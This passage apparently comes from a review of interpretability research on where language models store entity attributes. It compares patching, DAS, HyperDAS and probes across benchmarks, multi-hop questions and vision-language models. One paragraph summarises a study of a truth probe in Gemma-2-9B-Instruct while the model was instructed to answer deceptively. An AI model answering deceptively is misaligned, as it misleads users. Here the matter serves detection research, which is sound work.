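When the donor prompt asked about a different attribute from the test prompt, whole-vector patches did badly at the last prompt token in later layers, whereas DAS did well in layers 18 and 19 of 26. By that depth the whole vector already holds the donor's answer, so a patch meant to change only the country also overwrites the answer to a question about language.

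Other donors were ordinary Wikipedia sentences that mention a city but contain no question about it. With these donors, whole-vector patches scored around 50 percent or lower at both positions in every layer. DAS also did worse than with question prompts, but it found a meaningful signal at the final entity token in the middle layers.

The Wikipedia donors are the better test of a stored attribute. When a sentence only mentions Tokyo, nothing in particular requires the model to represent Japan at the sentence's last token, but it may do so at the token "Tokyo" for use if a question follows. The comparison therefore favours the entity token as a place to find an attribute that no one has asked for yet. But it covers only one attribute in one small model, and with every method Mueller and colleagues found the country harder to isolate than the continent or language.

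### A method that chooses its own tokens

In both benchmarks, the researchers chose which tokens to patch. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second neural network to choose them. This network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and has access to the vectors that Llama-3-8B computes for both prompts. It selects a token to read from in the donor prompt, a token to write to in the test prompt, and the directions to copy between them.

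HyperDAS averaged 84.7 on RAVEL, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS at the final entity token. In a sample of three-token city names, HyperDAS read from the final token in at least 95 percent of donor prompts but usually wrote to the second-to-last token.

If an attribute had a single location, the best place to read it should also be the best place to replace it. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a symmetric version, which must use the same rule for reading and writing. Its average was only 76.9. The scores for each type of entity don't support the conclusion that nearly all of the gain came from letting the two positions differ, although the average seems to suggest it. The scores in the table are averages of the Cause and Isolate scores that Sun and colleagues report.

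| Type of entity | Multi-task DAS, fixed token | HyperDAS, free choice | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupations | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical objects | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verbs | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |

Most of the symmetric version's loss comes from verbs, where the task is to change the past tense or the singular form. For cities, it did slightly better than the free-choice version and 17 points better than the fixed-token method. It also favoured the final token of the name for both reading and writing, which is the position multi-task DAS uses, so most of the improvement for cities must come from something other than a better position.

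One likely reason HyperDAS scores higher than multi-task DAS is that it adapts its directions to each description and pair of prompts, whereas multi-task DAS learns one fixed set per attribute. HyperDAS also takes about 2.4 times as much computation to train, and its best-scoring version changed more than one token 53 percent of the time. The training and test prompts differed, but most of the cities appeared in both, so the scores don't measure how well HyperDAS would handle new cities.

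Sun and colleagues found that a method this flexible can learn to get a high Isolate score even when its directions don't isolate the attribute. When the network had access to the attribute queried in the test prompt, it learned to make no change whenever that wasn't the attribute it was supposed to change. They prevented this by hiding the mention of the attribute and every token after it from the network.

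Training penalized the network for matching one donor token with several tokens in the test prompt. When this penalty was too strong, the network blended the vectors of all the tokens. It then scored almost perfectly as long as blending was allowed, but failed completely when each token had to have a single partner.

These safeguards make the final results more credible, but successfully writing an attribute to a token doesn't show that the model normally stores it there. Suppose that HyperDAS writes Japan to the second-last token of a city's name at layer 15. Attention heads in later layers can read it directly from there or first copy it to the name's final token. The original vector at the final token remains in place, which may protect the other attributes. The city scores fit this explanation, since the version that wrote to the earlier token had a higher Isolate score than the symmetric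 version (93.9 against 90.9) but a lower Cause score (70.8 against 76.9).

The same caution applies to the choices in other layers. HyperDAS read from the entity at layers 7, 15 and 29 of 32, but layer 15 was the only one where it wrote mostly to the entity. At layer 7 its choices were erratic and included the marker that begins the text. At layer 29 it often chose punctuation in prompts written in JSON, a format for structured data. Sun and colleagues note that such tokens were not previously known to store attributes.

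A simpler explanation is that few useful options remained. Layer 29 is far above the switch layer in this model, so replacing the entity's vector there changes little. The last prompt token is the obvious alternative, but it usually comes after the mention of the attribute, and the safeguard hides it. HyperDAS is therefore good evidence that attributes can be read from the final entity token, but it doesn't fairly compare that token with the last prompt token as a place to write them.

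### Shifting a birth year

One striking failure in RAVEL involved the birth years of Nobel laureates. For laureates it had not seen, no method changed the birth year to the donor's more than 2.3 percent of the time. However, the test counts only the exact year as correct, and Huang and colleagues patched laureates' names at layer 7. Experiments that measure whether the answer moves earlier or later have had more encouraging results.

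Heinzerling and Inui predicted birth years from names in Llama-2-13B using partial least squares, a form of regression that looks for directions along which the vectors vary together with the label. To test whether the model uses these directions, they added a multiple of one direction to the entity's vector and asked the model for the birth year again. They kept the multiples within the range found in their training data. The table shows the model's answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, as the multiple goes from one end of that range to the other.

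| Direction | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1815 | 1619 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| Second | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1940 | 1955 | 0.87 |
| Fifth | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1964 | 2012 | 0.98 |

The rank correlation measures how consistently a stronger edit gives a later year, across all the strengths tested. The years mostly shift the expected way, so the model responds to edits along these directions. But the years change in jumps, and a given strength doesn't correspond to a fixed number of years. Edits along the second direction can make Popper younger but not older. Along the first, a moderate negative edit gives 1619, while the strongest negative edit gives 1815. The sixth direction has a rank correlation of only 0.39.

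Other properties behave similarly. When Heinzerling and Inui edited a model's representation of the population of Zittau, a small German town, the model's answers ranged from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the strength of the edit and the answer.

This test is weaker than subspace patching in one respect. An edit of chosen strength can show that a direction raises or lowers the model's answer, but not that the model uses a person's natural value along that direction to determine their birth year. Heinzerling and Inui also note large side effects, so a direction that shifts the birth year doesn't necessarily represent only the birth year.

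### Good predictions and poor control

Emneby and colleagues swapped people's values along birth-year probes in Llama-2-7B, using real donors. They had fitted the probes to 8,000 names at layer 8. Each prompt was a name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade.

The comparison covers a probe with no penalty on large weights, a probe with such a penalty, and a single direction learned by DAS. Both error columns give mean squared errors, the first for birth years scaled to a variance of one and the second for decades.

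| Direction | Error in predicting the birth year | Error in the decade after patching | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

Patching along the unpenalised probe's direction leaves the error at 13.7, the same as with no patch. The DAS direction steers best but predicts the birth year poorly. The penalised probe's direction is fairly close to the DAS direction, even though Emneby and colleagues fitted the probe only to predict birth years and used patching only to choose the size of the penalty.

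As explained earlier, a probe without a penalty can give large weights to chance correlations. For a direction unrelated to birth year, the typical weight is

$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the label, $\sigma_v$ that of the vectors along the direction, and $n$ the number of people. With 8,000 people and $\sigma_f = 1$, chance gives a direction with $\sigma_v = 1$ a weight of about 0.011. If $\sigma_v = 0.01$, the weight is about 1.1, a hundred times larger. With the penalty that Emneby and colleagues chose ($\lambda = 10^4$), these weights fall to about 0.005 and 0.00009.

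The probe without a penalty therefore points mostly along directions in which names barely differ. Swapping two people's values along these directions changes almost nothing in the vector, so it is unlikely to change the answer. To test whether several of these directions might matter in combination, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the 100 components that the probe weighted most. They found no direction that affected the output.

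The penalised probe gives little weight to the strongest component of the vectors because that component has little to do with birth year. The component's variance is 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the probe's direction, so a penalty doesn't simply favour the directions with the most variance.

Testing on new people exposes the problem in this case. When Emneby and colleagues split the names into training and test sets, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's stayed at about 0.28. But a test set won't always reveal the problem. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one, yet patching along the unpenalised probe's direction had no effect.

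Researchers usually choose a probe's regularization penalty by accuracy on held-out data, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for places and dates. That guards against overfitting, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the probe's direction. One remedy is to fit probes with a range of penalties, patch along each probe's direction, and keep the penalty that moves the model's answers closest to those for the donors.

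Even the penalised probe gives only partial control. The root-mean-square error between the predicted decade and the donor's is about 3.7 decades without a patch, 2.7 with the penalised probe and 2.5 with DAS. Since DAS does little better, one direction at the end of the name probably isn't enough for full control. Heinzerling and Inui found that most of the information they could read about numeric properties lay in two to six dimensions. The evidence on penalties comes from one language model, and the theory covers regression on continuous labels, not the classifiers that most probing studies use.

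In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a related mismatch for a truth probe at the last prompt token in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the vector at that token into features, then made two rankings of the features, one by how closely they matched the probe's direction and one by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only about 12 percent of the top features appeared in both rankings.

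Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe ranked highly changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. Some of this difference is expected, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The 6 percent figure is more informative, because removing those features shifted the probe's output more than removing the shared ones did. When they selected features by how active they were as well as how well they matched the probe, removing them changed 17.6 percent of answers. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses at the last prompt token, just as they can be at the end of a name.

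## Cases in which the entity token does not hold what the model uses

Choosing better directions doesn't help when the information is at another token. In most of the experiments so far, the prompt named an entity and the model had learned the attribute in training, so the final entity token was a sensible place to look. It is a worse place when the prompt states the attribute, when the prompt never names the entity, or when the model gives the right answer without having learned the fact.

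### A dog called Pepper

In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) gave two small Qwen models the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" Neither model can have learned the dog's name in training, so the early layers have no stored fact to add at "dog". The first "dog" comes before "Pepper", so the causal mask keeps the name out of its vector. Only the vector at the second "dog", in the question, can contain the name.

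Jumle ran the same prompt with "Rocky" as the name, then copied vectors from the Pepper run into the Rocky run. Let $D$ be the score of "Pepper" minus the score of "Rocky" after "Your dog's name is". The share of the difference that a patch recovers is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Rocky}}}{D_{\text{Pepper}} - D_{\text{Rocky}}}$$

Patching the second "dog" recovered 0.00 in both models, at every layer and every band of five layers. Patching the name recovered 1.00 until the last few layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and until a sharp drop at layer 19 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jumle also blocked attention from the answer position to the second "dog", which had no effect. Blocking attention from the same position to "Pepper" removed 59 percent of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and only in the last five-layer window. Jumle attributes the rest to other tokens that relay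 the name.

The patching supports the claim that the model doesn't use a copy of the name at the position of "dog". Jumle concludes that no copy is there, but one could be present without affecting the answer, because later tokens can read "Pepper" where the prompt states it. The test covered only seven facts, but the contrast between 0.00 and 1.00 leaves little doubt that these two models don't use such a copy.

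A probe for the dog's name should therefore read the token "Pepper", or the last prompt token in late layers. If the probe reads "dog" instead and fails, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the name.

Jumle's main experiment suggests that the tokens after a stated fact carry little of it in a usable form. The experiment measured how "My dog's name is Pepper" changes the vectors of a follow-up message and averaged the change over that message's tokens. It then added this average to the vectors in a new conversation that didn't mention the dog. Replies used the fact properly at most 15 percent of the time, compared with 96 to 98 percent when the fact was in the prompt. When the added vector was scaled up, the model often produced loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". Some of this failure comes from adding one fixed vector at every position, which disrupts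 the text regardless of what the vector contains.

### Pointers and values

The second "dog" may still help the model find the name. A token that doesn't hold the value can still hold a pointer, which directs later attention to where the value is. Jumle's patch could not have detected a pointer to a position, because "Pepper" and "Rocky" occupy the same position in the two prompts, so the pointer would be the same in both.

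Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, explain how such a pointer can work. The weight that an attention head at position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ depends on how well two projections of their vectors match:

$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's matrices, and $d$ is the length of the projected vectors. Suppose $x_i$ contains a label such as "second drink in the story" and $x_j$ contains a matching label next to the word "coffee". The match produces a large weight, and the head then copies "coffee" to position $i$. Before that step, $x_i$ has to contain only the label.

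Prakash and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, with stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer to the question is "coffee". The donor story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink in that story.

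In one experiment, the vector at the prompt's final colon was copied from the donor story into the first story. The model should then answer "tea" if the vector holds the value, and "beer", which is wrong in both stories, if it holds a pointer to the first drink. Patches in layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea". The "beer" answers are strong evidence for a pointer, because a patch that carried a drink could only have carried one from the donor story.

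In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the characters and containers also hold labels for their order. Swapping these labels while keeping the vectors at the drinks fixed redirects the model's answer. Because the drink comes after the name in each sentence, a probe at the name cannot recover the drink, even if the model relies on the name's label to find it. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) suggests that such a token may serve as an address the model uses to find the value.

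A single token can hold different things at different layers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched activations in a vision-language model that answers with a letter. The word for a shape held the request up to layer 19 and a pointer around layer 20. At a later colon, patching transferred the pointer in layers 23 to 29 and the letter itself from layer 30. A probe for the letter at the colon could therefore fail at layer 24, even though patching the colon there already redirects the answer.

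A researcher can test for a pointer by changing the label and leaving the attribute values alone. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses prompts that list two entities, each paired with its attributes, and then name one entity again. The intervention changes the vector at that last mention by subtracting the average vector for entities from the first pair and adding the average for entities from the second. If the model then gives the other entity's attribute, the original vector held a label for the pair.

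*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a pointer that refers to the value's own token rather than to an order, and that fails if that token is absent from the prompt. An experiment whose donor stories use only new drinks could miss such a pointer, so it should also include donors that use the same drinks in a different arrangement.

### Copying names and tracking boxes

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied a case where the value the model has to copy is a famous name. One of their prompts tells Qwen3-8B that Einstein is the user's friend and asks for the friend's name, so the question is about "my friend" and the value is "Einstein".

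They first let the last token receive information about the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers. The model produced the name with windows in the second half of its 36 layers, but never with windows in the first half. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end.

The surrounding words also matter. When He and colleagues stopped these words from attending to the name but still let the last token attend to it, the model gave a different form of the name almost half the time, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". In two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong answer, such as "Mouse" for "Nobel" in a list of words. In those templates, the last token attended less to the name than before, and restoring its original attention brought back the right person in almost every case.

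When the last token could attend to the surrounding words but not to "Einstein", almost all the answers were wrong. The surrounding words seem to guide attention towards the name rather than store it, so a failed probe for "Einstein" at "friend" wouldn't show that "friend" is irrelevant.

He et al. report an exception in which adding a correct description after a name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", let the model recover more names without attending to the names themselves. A wrong profession or "a human" barely helped. They infer that a correct, closely related description can store the entity. But the model could also have guessed "Einstein" from "a physicist", and guessing would also fail with a wrong profession or "a human". Ruling this out would require replacing the name with a meaningless token, keeping "a physicist", and counting how often the model still says "Einstein".

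Other prompts change the facts as they go along. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used prompts that describe seven boxes, then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end with "Box 1 contains the". The box is the entity, and its contents are the attribute.

At the last token in CodeLlama-13B, linear probes predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 0.9 accuracy (chance is about 0.5). Probes that predicted which box each object was in stayed below 0.3 accuracy for objects the prompt had mentioned (chance is about 0.12). The model evidently doesn't collect the contents of all seven boxes there. Tang and colleagues also found no running record of the boxes' contents at the instructions, so a probe for a box's contents should read the last prompt token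 after a question about that box.

For newly added objects, Tang and colleagues traced a chain of attention heads that uses the object's position in the text as a pointer. Heads at the queried box number pick up this position, heads at the last token collect it, and later heads use it to attend to the object. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which some heads write the box's identity at the box token and later heads read out the result.

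After "Remove the jar from Box 2", Tang and colleagues could detect the removal with a probe at both "jar" and "2", and more accurately at "2". When they erased the probe's directions at "2", the model still left the jar out of its answer. When they erased them at "jar" in early layers, the model included the jar again. The model therefore used the information about the removal at "jar" rather than at "2".

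The box number comes after "jar" in the instruction, so a removal mark at "jar" can't be specific to that box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would drop an object even when the instruction named the wrong box. They tested prompts in which the hat is in Box 3, the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the object in 84 percent of these cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 percent. Erasing the mark at the object token in the best layer corrected 66 percent of CodeLlama's errors and 59 percent of Llama's. A probe at the box number would have suggested that the model tracks removals box by box.

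### Two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", a model needs to identify John Lennon, but no token in the prompt names him. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, call Lennon the bridge entity. They used Patchscopes to look for him in the vectors at "Imagine" and "is". Patchscopes inserts a vector into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. To exclude shortcuts, the researchers dropped questions that the model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer".

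The table covers questions that the models answered correctly. It shows how often the method found each entity and, in brackets, the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model (layers) | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Yoko Ono at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
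| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) |

The first step, from the song to Lennon, usually happens at the entity token "Imagine" in early layers, and that token holds Lennon as an attribute, as in standard recall. A probe for the final answer, Yoko Ono, should read the token "is", where the answer appears in later layers.

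Biran and colleagues propose that the model moves Lennon's identity to the last token, "is", and looks up his spouse there. But in three of the Llama models, Yoko Ono appears at "is" in an earlier layer, on average, than Lennon does. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show the order for any one question. Still, the model may not need a recognisable representation of John Lennon at the last token before it can produce the answer there.

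Finding Lennon at "Imagine" is also weak evidence that the model will answer correctly. Biran and colleagues compared questions the models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite getting both facts right separately. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was readable in 46 percent of cases in both groups, and in Pythia 6.9B it was readable slightly more often when the model answered incorrectly.

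One reason for the failures may be that the model finishes the first step only after the layers that could have looked up the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same token and running the model on from there. For 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, at least one such copy produced the right answer, but a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs of layers to try. Without a comparison against irrelevant vectors, it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from giving the model extra layers and how much from trying so many changes.

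Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented people and on questions with up to four steps, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of Jennifer?" Linear probes could read all four people along the chain only at the last prompt token, and did poorly at the other tokens after the name.

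To test whether the model used these people, they replaced the last token's vector with the one from a question that differed in only one of the four people. Changing the first person had its strongest effect in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. The third and fourth mattered in successively deeper layers. Replacing the vectors at earlier tokens had no effect. This model therefore does the whole chain of lookups at the last token, and someone probing at "Jennifer" would wrongly conclude that it never identifies her instructor.

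The difference from Biran and colleagues' results may come from training. Yao and colleagues trained their model only on these facts and this type of question, with about two million examples of the four-step questions, whereas pretrained models learn to add many facts about an entity at its name. The methods also differ, and a trained probe can detect information that Patchscopes can't turn into a description.

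Word order matters here too. In both studies, the relations come before the entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found strong evidence of the bridge entity at the token for the first relation by layer 5. The final answer began to rise at the token for the second relation only after that layer. In a phrase like "Mozart's mother's birthplace", "mother" is therefore the natural place to look for the mother's identity, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

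### Entities in images

A prompt can also show an entity instead of naming it. A vision-language model turns an image into a series of vectors, or image tokens, which its language model processes alongside the text. If a user shows the model a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which country it is in, the prompt doesn't contain the glacier's name, and no image token corresponds to the last token of a name.

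*Too Late to Recall* compared 14 such models with their underlying language models, which received the entity's name in text. It counted only questions for which the model had correctly identified the entity in the image, but 11 of the 14 still answered fewer questions correctly than their language models did. The study then added noise to either the name or the image to estimate which layers and tokens mattered for recall. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of five models answered correctly, and whether the early site at the entity also appeared when the entity was an image.

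| Model | Entity named in text | Entity shown in image | Early site with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | No |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | No |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | Yes |

For images, the three LLaVA models had only the later site, at the last token in middle to late layers. These models add an image encoder to an existing language model with relatively little further training. Gemma was trained on images and text together from the start, and Qwen2.5-VL had much more training on images.

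The proposed explanation is that the LLaVA models recognise the entity too late. By the time they identify the glacier, the computation has passed the early MLPs that would have looked up its country. To test when the entity becomes readable, the study trained linear probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object an image showed, using the average vector over the question's tokens. Accuracy in the LLaVA models was poor until the middle-to-late layers and then rose sharply, whereas in Gemma and Qwen it was high throughout. The probes show when the object becomes readable from the question's tokens, which could be later than when the image tokens first encode it.

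The study also took early MLP outputs that the language model computed at the entity's written name and copied them into the LLaVA models' image runs. It tested only questions that the language model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. The patch corrected 35 percent of them. Patching at a random position corrected 16 percent, and copying the model's own later vectors back into earlier layers, as Biran and colleagues had done, corrected 13 percent.

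This is good evidence that the missing early outputs matter, though the comparison favours the main method. The main method chose the position where the patch seemed most likely to produce the language model's answer, and that answer was always correct. Copying vectors backwards did no better than random patching here, which also weakens the case for using it in two-step questions.

Identifying the glacier with a probe at the image tokens does not show that the model can recall the glacier's country. In the LLaVA models, the place to probe for the country is the last prompt token, in middle to late layers. If a probe finds no country anywhere, the fact may still be in the model's weights, and a simple check is to give the model the glacier's name in text.

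Asking the models to reason in writing before answering lets them produce such a name themselves. This raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28 to 37 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28 to 43 percent, but it didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most of the vision-language models gained more than their language models did, as expected if the written name gives them access to the early lookup.

### Guesses and surface cues

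A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. Most studies of recall select prompts by whether the answer is correct, which can't separate the two. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built datasets called PRISM to do so for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They distinguish four situations:

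- Exact recall: the model gives the right answer about a well-known entity, repeats it across several wordings of the question, and shows no sign of relying on cues in the name or wording.
- Heuristics: the model is just as consistent, but the person is invented, so it can only be using a cue such as a Korean-sounding name.
- Guesswork: the answer is of the right type, such as a city, but changes with the wording.
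- Generic text: the sentence continues without stating a fact of this kind.

They then repeated causal tracing on each group. In GPT-2 XL, the peak at the final entity token in the middle MLP layers appeared clearly only for exact recall. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the last prompt token mattered most. For heuristics, no single position was decisive in the tracing results, but projecting the MLP outputs onto the vocabulary suggested that late MLPs at the last prompt token produce those answers too.

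Attention knockout, which here blocked the last token's attention to the entity, also affected the groups differently. It lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesswork and 7 percent for generic text, but did not lower it for heuristics. The lack of a drop is surprising if the model relies on how a name sounds, but the heuristics group also includes answers that depend only on the question's wording, such as naming London for anyone's birthplace. Information about the name may also have reached the last token before the blocked layers.

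When Saynova and colleagues mixed prompts answered by exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the mix showed the familiar peak at the entity token, although the heuristic and guesswork prompts don't show it on their own. This matters for earlier results because many tracing studies use a dataset of 1,209 facts, of which Saynova and colleagues judge that 510 could rest on surface cues and 365 are too obscure for the model to have memorised. They don't claim that this overturns the earlier findings, and their exact-recall prompts support the entity token's role more strongly than the mixed ones do. However, their sorting is imperfect, and the results within each group also vary with how probable the answer is.

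When the model guesses an attribute instead of recalling it, a probe should read the last prompt token after the late MLPs, where the answer forms. A probe at the entity token can mislead researchers in two ways. It may pick up a cue in the name, which makes the model appear to know a fact it never learned. Or it may find nothing, and researchers who see the model answer correctly may then search other tokens for a stored fact that doesn't exist. A words-only baseline helps with the first problem, and so does testing the probe on invented names, because the model has no stored facts about them.
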